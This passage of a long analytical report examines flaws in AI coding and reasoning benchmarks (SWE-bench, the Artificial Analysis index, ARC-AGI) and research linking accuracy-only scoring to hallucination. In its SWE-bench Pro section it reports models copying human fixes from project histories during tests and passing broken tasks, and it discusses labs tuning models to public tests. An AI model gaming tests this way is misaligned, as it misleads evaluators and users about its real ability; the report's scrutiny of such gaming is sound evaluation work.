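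*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This is closer to OpenAI's estimate than it looks, because OpenAI also counted tasks that can be passed too easily.

The figures for Pro are hard to reconcile. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it would have had to pass at least a third of the broken tasks too.

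Weak tests that let incomplete fixes through explain some of this. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. By their count, the main fault in about another 25% was an overly strict test or incomplete or misleading instructions. The best model must have passed at least a fifth of this second group too. It may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, as a good programmer sometimes can, or remembered the answer.

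A model may also have looked the answer up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to *XRepoSkill* (2026), the official test setup includes each project's history and an internet connection, and the human fix is in the public history. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test rather than remembering it. It is also easier to prevent, and *XRepoSkill* did so by running the tasks in a separate setup that blocked both the history and the internet.

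### How much of the rise was real

The flaws in Verified are too small to explain most of the climb. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth about 6 points, while the best score rose by almost 48 points from August 2024 to February 2026. Strict tests also lowered scores by rejecting correct work. Contamination could have raised scores on the sound tasks too, and nobody outside the labs can say by how much. But memorization alone can't easily explain the gains in the open training experiments, where the same base model went from 7% to 40% after training on other projects.

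The final gain, from 74.9% to 80.9%, looks much weaker. It amounts to 30 tasks, about as many as the nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved. OpenAI doesn't say these are the same tasks, but better recall could account for the whole gain.

Pro is harder to judge. The score rose 57 points in eight months, faster than any rise on Verified. At least 10 points of the final score came from broken tasks, and copying may have added more. Still, models had probably improved a good deal, because sound tasks must account for at least 50 of the 80.3 points. It is not known how many of those points the models earned without copying.

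These scores also measure a fairly narrow skill. *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports that the average fix in Verified changes fewer than 12 lines of code. Some of its own 500 tasks require knowledge from other repositories or from scientific fields, and others have solutions that average more than 1,000 lines. The tasks were still hard for strong agents in early 2026. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tested frontier agents on 119 scientific software tasks and found that giving them more information could raise their average scores without reliably leading to complete repairs.

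Most of the rise to about 75% on Verified was probably real progress at small repairs in well-known Python projects. Frontier labs would have wanted that progress anyway, since coding assistants sell well, so we can't tell from the scores how much of it the leaderboard caused. SWE-bench had its clearest influence on the format of training tasks, because so many developers built environments around a GitHub issue, a repository and hidden tests.

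### What labs quoted next

If labs cared about SWE-bench only as a measure, they should have dropped Verified soon after OpenAI's audit, but they did so unevenly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reviews what the labs published that spring.

OpenAI switched quickly to Pro, which it had begun reporting before the audit came out. Its April launch post for GPT-5.5 gave a Pro score and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic kept reporting Verified, the older test. Its release of Claude Opus 4.7 gave results on Verified, Pro and a multilingual version, with a footnote saying that its checks had flagged some problems in all three as possibly memorised.

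Labs also turned to tests that only they can run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE", an internal benchmark, but published nothing about the test's contents or rival models' scores. In May, Cursor, which makes a code editor, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with results on its own CursorBench. Secret tests are hard for rivals to train for, but they let a company choose a test that suits its own model.

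Researchers have been slower to move on from Pro. *XRepoSkill* came out in September, two months after OpenAI's retraction, and its main results still come from 200 Pro tasks. It also uses DeepSWE, a newer test whose makers write the tasks themselves instead of collecting them from public projects.

A withdrawn test can thus keep much of its influence on training for months, especially when its replacement has the same form. A lab that had built training environments for Verified could use them for Pro without important changes. The July retraction made Pro scores less respectable to quote, but the environments remained just as useful, and models kept what they had already learned from them.

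### The case for an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a rule that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would record who reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the operators did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for those. The rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks too. He cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, though most of these executives will never inspect a test themselves.

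The second score is the part most likely to affect training. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken. One model solves 95% of the sound tasks and 45% of the broken ones, and another solves 85% and 68%. Both score about 80% overall, but the first is clearly better at programming. If buyers could see both numbers, a lab would gain much less by training its model to guess what will pass a broken test.

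When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it released its reviewers' notes on every task they screened. Ganhotra complains that for the two audits in 2026, it published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so other people can't use them to calculate a clean score.

The rule would be awkward for secret tests. Publishing the details that a test requires gives away part of the answers, so the operator would probably have to show them to an outside auditor instead. Reviews are also expensive, although OpenAI says AI agents now make it much easier to find faulty tasks.

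An audit trail also can't show whether a model has practised too narrowly. A model trained on thousands of imitation bug fixes would do well on the clean tasks too. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers found this problem only because they also had the models write tests, a different task, and saw the scores fall.

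## What happens to scores when the questions are hidden

Researchers have checked for memorisation by writing new questions for old tests and seeing whether models' scores drop. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight in its Intelligence Index to tests whose questions or answers labs can't see. The best open-weight models then fell much further behind the leader. This suggests that their makers may have tuned them to the public tests, but doesn't prove it.

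That inference is valid only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Matching the difficulty is fairly simple for school arithmetic, but much less so for an index in which half the weight moved to different tests at once.

### Retests with new questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. The two sets were matched on number of solution steps, answer size and how often people solved the problems. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to drop further, which points to memorisation. The best models from OpenAI, Google and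 Anthropic scored about the same on both sets.

Faults in the original test can make a comparison like this less reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid. If the replacements have fewer faults, a model that hasn't memorised the original questions should score higher on them. The same effect could hide some memorisation in other models by offsetting the drop in their scores. Many of the faults must be minor, though, since good models' answers matched GSM8K's answer key more than 90% of the time.

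Testing models on new questions doesn't reveal whether they were trained on that kind of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared more than 50 open models and found that those released after November 2023 beat older ones on GSM8K and MMLU, even when both had used the same amount of computing power in pretraining. When they fine-tuned all the models on the same training data for each test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, so most of it had apparently come from earlier training on similar questions. Outsiders can only run this experiment on models they can download and train, which rules out most frontier models.

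Yearly competitions supply new questions, so nobody has to write them specially to test models. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths contests as soon as the problems came out. It compared scores on AIME 2024, whose problems had long been online, with scores on AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 scores. The top models still did well on other new contests that were harder than AIME, so they had real mathematical ability as well as some familiarity with old problems.

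The researchers in all three studies could hold difficulty or practice constant, but the new versions of the Artificial Analysis index had no such control.

### From 20% private to 60%

On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. It said the change "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". The main addition was AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects the company built with industry experts. The company also dropped GPQA, the science test, because the best models had nearly mastered it.

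In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA, in which a model carries out business tasks across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. This raised the private share to 45%. Version 5, released on 28 October, raised it to 60%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

Labs have a reason to care about the result. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

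"Private" can mean several things. For AutomationBench-AA, the company runs 657 tasks that Zapier, the benchmark's maker, holds back from a larger set. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the solutions are secret and an official server grades the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, new in version 5, has 132 private coding tasks from Cognition, a company that builds AI coding tools. The index also includes AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which wrong answers lose points.

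All of these make it harder to train on the test questions, but a lab can still train on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* links to sample AA-Briefcase tasks and the harness, and includes the exact instructions given to every model. It also identifies the three language models used as judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compare pairs of submissions on quality of analysis and professional appearance. A lab could write thousands of similar office projects, use the same three models as graders, and reward its own model for submissions they rate highly. If this training worked, it would also raise the model's score on the hidden tasks, so hiding them would not reveal it.

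To test a model that only its maker can run, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to the maker's servers. The judges, which are other companies' models, receive the grading criteria as well. A lab could in principle save this material, although there is no public evidence that any lab has.

### Did the models that fell owe their scores to tuning?

The leader beat the best open-weight model by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* confirms the score of 46. Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. The best score among open models already available to download was 32.

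IT之家 concludes that version 5 removed the points that models had gained by optimising for public questions. It also reports a less noticed change in the scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, shown in the last two rows of the table. Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several effort settings, which control how long the model reasons before it answers.

| | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
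| Weight of private questions or answers | 45% | 60% |
| Leader's margin over the best open-weight model | 3 points | 12 points |
| Score of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | 42 or more | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5: gap between effort settings | 20 points | 29 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: gap between effort settings | about 10 points | 20 points |

(Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3 above a model with 42 points on version 4.3.)

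Two effort settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 serve as a control, because they have had exactly the same training and so neither can be more tuned to public questions than the other. The gap between them still grew by 9 points on version 5, the same increase as between the leader and the best open model. The new tests evidently separate strong performers from weak ones more than the old tests did. A model that was already somewhat behind would therefore have fallen further behind on version 5 even if its developers had never looked at a benchmark.

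This control is imperfect because a model may recall a familiar answer with little reasoning but need much more for an unfamiliar problem. Part of the wider gap between effort settings would then come from familiarity with the old tests. Still, the comparison shows that the drop in the open models' scores can be explained without assuming anything special about how their makers trained them.

The makeup of version 5 supports the same conclusion. Half of the index's weight moved, much of it from one public test to another.

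| Test | Change in weight | Private questions or answers? |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | −10 | No |
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | −10 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −10 | No |
| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | −5 | No |
| GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | −5 | No |
| CritPt | −10 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | +15 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks in a command line) | +15 | No |
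| HLE-Diamond (a revised Humanity's Last Exam) | +10 | No |
| CritPt version 2, hard subset | +10 | Yes |

Scores for Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro replaced, give an idea of how much this reshuffle could matter. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists results on both the old and new tests. The model scored 59.5% on SciCode, 88.7% on AA-LCR and 46.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. At their old weights, these three public tests gave it about 15 of a possible 25 index points. It scored only 8.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 26.9% on HLE-Diamond, which together give it about 4 of a possible 25. Replacing the first three tests with these two, which are also public, would alone have lowered Kimi K3's index score by about 11 points.

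The two new public tests also account for much of the gap between K3.1 Pro and the leaders. On HLE-Diamond, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, a difference worth 3.1 index points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%, a difference worth 4.4 points between those two models. IT之家 says the gaps are most glaring on these two tests.

Defenders of the tuning explanation can reasonably reply that a new public test is as unfamiliar as a private one to a model that finished training before the test appeared. If a lab had drilled its model on SciCode and the original Humanity's Last Exam, the model would lose points on any new test, public or private. The label "private" therefore doesn't distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones when the public tests are new, though it should do so better as they age.

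Results on the private tests give little support to the tuning explanation. On AutomationBench-AA, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%, third among the results Artificial Analysis announced, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%. On FrontierCode 2.0, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also open, scored 28%, against 25.7% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. With 132 tasks, that difference is well within the noise, but the open model appears to have at least matched the closed one. If open models depended on having seen the questions, they should have done badly on both tests.

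Scores on FrontierCode can also fall a long way between versions, and exposure to public questions can't explain this because both versions are private. Kimi K3 scored 43.6% on version 1.1. The newer K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on version 2.0, even though it beats K3 on the other tests for which both models have scores. In version 2.0, a change to a project's code has to pass tests and meet a set of quality criteria, and it scores zero if it fails any check that would block a merge.

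A new version of a benchmark can also raise a model's score. Kimi K3 scored 23.4% on CritPt and 40.5% on the hard subset of version 2, even though the solutions to both are secret. Models can run code in an offline sandbox in version 2, which probably more than offsets the harder problems.

Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately for this reason. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. He adds that a difference in score can't show which part of a model's design or training caused it.

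The open models' fall on version 5 is therefore weak evidence that their makers had tuned them to the old tests, because the new mix of harder tests would have produced much the same pattern without tuning.

### Kimi's jump on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Kimi's gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is more suggestive than its losses. The benchmark has 66 command-line tasks in fields including software, machine learning, security and hardware. Artificial Analysis gives every model three attempts at each task and reports the average.

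According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Its lead over Gemini is only four attempts out of 198, which means very little. But Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 12.6%, and the rise from 25 successes to 133 is too large to be chance.

Artificial Analysis marks the test as public and added it to the index in September, after Kimi K3 came out and before K3.1 Pro reached the ranking in October. Moonshot therefore had a reason to train for the test and at least several weeks to do so.

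Kimi K3 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version that 4.0 replaced in the index. On 4.0 it was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 39.9%, although the two models were no more than 5 points apart on the index as a whole. These results suggest that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 for the old tasks and that the skill didn't carry over. Alternatively, the new tasks may need more persistence or wider knowledge than Kimi K3 has. Faulty grading is unlikely to be the cause, because Kimi K3's score did not change on version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks with corrected graders.

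A comparison of gains from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro gives some support to each side.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6% | 67.2% | 55 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 8.1% | 34% | 26 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 26.9% | 37% | 10 points |

The model improved most on the test that was in the index before the model's release, less on a newer test in the same format, and least on exam questions. Moonshot would get this pattern if it trained the model for command-line work in general, which many customers want. Training on close imitations of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would also produce the pattern, if some of the skill carried over to science tasks.

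FrontierCode also tests programming, and it keeps its tasks secret. K3.1 Pro leads on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on FrontierCode it came behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and roughly level with Gemini 4 Argon. That gap makes K3.1 Pro look somewhat tuned to the public test. However, the two tests measure different things, and a program that does its job in a terminal can still be too untidy for a project's maintainers to accept.

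Moonshot very probably trained K3.1 Pro for command-line tasks, since a rise this steep is hard to get any other way. It is unknown whether Moonshot based that training on Terminal-Bench in particular, or how narrow the training was.

### A comparison that would separate tuning from difficulty

The cleanest design is to write one large set of tasks, split it at random, publish half and keep the other half hidden. The random split makes the two halves equally difficult apart from noise, so a model that does clearly better on the published half has learned something about those particular tasks. The operators would have to make the split before publishing anything, and test models that finished training after publication.

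AutomationBench comes close to this, since its 657 hidden tasks are part of a larger set. With 657 tasks in each half, if each task were scored pass or fail, the difference between a model's two scores would have a standard error of at most 2.8 points, so a gap of 8 points would be hard to attribute to chance. With 66 tasks in each half, the standard error could be almost 9 points, and only a very large effect would be detectable.

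The people who wrote an existing test, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, could write new tasks after K3.1 Pro's release and run several models on them. Suppose three models all score about 65% on the old tasks, but on the new ones two score 50% and the third scores 35%. The new tasks are evidently harder, which explains the 15 points that all three models lost but not the further 15 that the third lost. The models should also perform about equally well on private tests, because a harder test can by itself widen the gap between a weak model and a strong one, as the effort settings showed.

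Statistics can do part of this work with existing scores. Item response theory, which examiners developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the same table of results. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This has the same form as Arena's formula, with a question in place of the opposing model. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses this kind of ability estimate for its Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. The same method could show whether a model does better on public tests, and worse on private ones, than its estimated ability predicts. One such result would be weak evidence of tuning, because models have real strengths and weaknesses, but the same pattern across many tests and several releases from one lab would be much harder to explain without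 it.

### ARC-AGI: practice on public puzzles, and a 37-point harness effect

ARC-AGI has used hidden questions from the start. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, publishes some puzzles for practice and ranks models on others it keeps private.

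In its review of the 2025 competition, the foundation reported signs that its public data had nonetheless entered the training of frontier models. The foundation gives models the grids as numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still translated the numbers into colours, and the colours matched the ones the benchmark uses. The model could hardly have guessed them, so its training data probably included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. The foundation said it couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

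The concern is that the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough for practice on the public set to help with both. Such gains would not be evidence that the hidden puzzles had leaked. The practice would be training for the task, and the resulting skill may be real. But the designers meant the test to measure how well a system handles novelty, and it loses much of that purpose once the format is familiar.

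The foundation's next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small interactive games. A model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day in September 2026. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model at any moment.

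Those features plausibly help because a game can take many moves, and the record of what the model has tried keeps growing. When software keeps the useful parts available, the model doesn't have to work out the same rule again. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. OpenAI said in its launch material that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a description that fits only the higher score.

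The 37-point difference involves no change in training, since both scores belong to the same finished model. It is about three times the gap that opened between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best open model on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Effort settings can also make a large difference. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on that index between its low and maximum settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A fall in scores can therefore be evidence of tuning only if the harness and the effort setting stayed the same.

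Astra may also have been trained to work well with OpenAI's context features, in which case post-training would account for part of the 99.9% score. OpenAI could test this by running an older model with the same features. Users may get results closer to the higher score if they run Astra through OpenAI's own tools, and closer to the lower score if they connect it to a plain harness.

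## The argument that accuracy scoring teaches models to guess

Hiding a test's questions makes them harder to memorise, but it doesn't change how the test awards points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the remaining hallucination in language models (plausible falsehoods stated confidently) to accuracy-only scoring, which gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

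According to this argument, pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about rarely mentioned facts. Under accuracy-only scoring, a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Developers optimise their models for such scores, so the models keep guessing even after post-training, which is supposed to stop them.

Whether leaderboards shape post-training depends on the claim that developers optimise for these scores. This is a claim about how companies behave, unlike the claims about pretraining and scoring, which rest on mathematics.

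### Errors left over from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A pretrained model imitates text, and people who write down a birthday usually state it plainly. Pretraining pushes the model to state dates about as often as people do, because hedging more than the training text does would make it worse at predicting that text. The model can learn Einstein's birthday because the training data repeats it many times. But if the data never mentions a person's birthday, the model has to guess one of 365 days, since no pattern links people to their birthdays.

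A method of Alan Turing's gives an estimate of the number of such gaps. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data.

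Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result. Take an even mixture of true statements and made-up ones, and call a statement "valid" if the model gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out some small correction terms, they show that:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half the statements. By this formula, nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The result holds even if the training data has no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know".

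The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but post-training doesn't have to preserve this. Kalai and Vempala had already noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that post-training reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated. Later training can therefore correct the errors that pretraining leaves.

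Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between rare facts and hallucination. But rarity doesn't explain every case. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

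Suppose a test asks for 1,000 birthdays that a model doesn't know. If the model says it doesn't know every time, it scores zero. If it guesses every time, it should get about three right, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite stating about 997 falsehoods.

The general proof is that abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

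Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as simply right or wrong and give essentially no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, a model gets zero whether it submits a broken fix or responds that it can't find the bug.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably count as unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

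The survey is small, and one of its leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Several of the benchmarks are also multiple choice with no option to abstain, so a model that guesses is following the instructions, which is quite different from inventing a birthday in conversation. Training a model to guess on these tests might encourage it to make up facts in conversation, but the survey can't show that this happens. The main finding is still hard to dispute, because anyone can read the scoring rules.

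### How large a penalty has to be

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a model is right with probability p, and a wrong answer costs L points, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if this is positive, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call this threshold t. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the test should therefore set the penalty at:

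L = t / (1 − t)

The table works this out for a question on which the model is 60% confident.

| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects.)

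A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, since answering would earn 0.6 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues don't claim to have invented penalties for wrong answers. Several Indian entrance exams use them, as does AA-Omniscience, and the American SAT once did.

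### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that announced the preprint, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table adds the score each model would get per 100 questions if a wrong answer lost one point.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
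| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that refused every question would outscore both.

The comparison also counts against a strong version of the argument. If OpenAI had been determined to maximise accuracy, it would not have released a model that declined to answer half the questions. It released this model in August 2025, when rankings were still usually based on accuracy. OpenAI may have decided that making far fewer errors was worth losing two points on one test, particularly if customers had complained about them. The model could also make up the loss on other tests.

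The newer model's accuracy deficit was larger when Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the Nature version. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

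GPT-5-mini had therefore been withholding guesses, most of which would have been wrong. The instruction made it answer about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than 6 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, a question might end with a note that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Earlier tests that penalized wrong answers usually didn't tell the model about the penalty.

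Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could do far more harm than one about an acronym. If a test doesn't state its penalty, it favours models that happen to be as cautious as its designers think they should be. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers.

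They also want the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to adopt open rubrics. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but a lab that improves its score on one may lose points on several accuracy tests that attract more attention.

The Nature version includes an experiment on whether scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says it doesn't know. The researchers tried this on four models in February 2026. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the method and then with it.

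| Model | Accuracy, standard question | Penalty of 1, standard question | Accuracy, open rubric | Penalty of 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

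On standard questions, the method lowered every model's accuracy, by as much as 13 points for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the method raised every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty.

Under the open rubric, the method produced small gains even when wrong answers carried no penalty. But the researchers had changed the method for that condition. Because abstaining was pointless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. It is reasonable for a model to adapt to rules it knows, but these gains came from having a second attempt, not from abstaining.

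Stating the penalty also helped, even without the method or any new training. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were still so overconfident without the method that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The experiment shows that accuracy-only scoring makes a useful technique look bad, but not that any lab has rejected such a technique for this reason.

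### Do developers optimise for accuracy?

Kalai and colleagues offer much less evidence for their claim about developers. They state in the Nature version that developers optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. They give no source for this and no example of a score changing a decision. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the research, called it "entirely theoretical". Three of the researchers had worked at OpenAI and may have seen such decisions, but they don't present the claim as a first-hand account.

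The benchmark results that labs report are weak evidence of how they train their models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI had published results on the same tests. The Olmo 3 team's constant testing and OpenAI's screening of candidate models are better evidence that benchmark scores affect some decisions.

Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration error as well as accuracy, so labs can report both. Models give a confidence level with each answer, and calibration error is the gap between that confidence and how often they are right. A model that gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 20% right has a calibration error of 70%. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed the results in mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70%, and none had reached 30% accuracy.

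Accuracy is nonetheless the exam's main metric, and labs quote it in their announcements. The scores xAI gave for Grok 4, for example, were all percentages of correct answers, which don't show how confident the model was when it was wrong.

Calibration error would be an imperfect substitute for accuracy. A model that got every question wrong but claimed 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Users would still see wrong answers, and some would ignore the warning. A model that was always right but claimed 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error.

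Accuracy is less dominant in what labs measure than in the rankings. Labs also publish other measures of reliability, often in less prominent places. OpenAI reported GPT-5's abstention and error rates in its system card, the long technical document released with the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. xAI, though, openly advertised Grok 4.1 as making fewer factual errors.

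The Nature experiment contains further evidence on this question, although the paper doesn't use it for this purpose. With a penalty of 1, a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so the two columns for standard questions show how often each model abstained.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Gain in accuracy when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | about 1% | 0 points |
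| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | about 7% | 1 point |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | about 4% | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | about 33% | 9 points |

Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok answered ordinary questions much as they did when told to guess, which fits the argument well. Claude abstained on a third of the questions, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Anthropic released the model even though it faced the same accuracy rankings as its rivals.

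The measures the companies publish match this pattern to some extent. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of SimpleQA accuracy used as a headline figure, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained. Anthropic reported a net score for the model that followed Opus 4.5. The match could arise because labs train for the measures they publish or because they choose to publish measures on which their models look good. The researchers ran every model on default settings and warn that the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison of the models.

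Labs probably do not simply maximise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and most of that fall happened while accuracy tests dominated. A weaker claim fits the evidence better: labs are slower to make their models cautious because caution lowers accuracy rankings. Some labs do so anyway, and it is unknown how much more caution they would add if it did not affect rankings.

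### Objections to the argument

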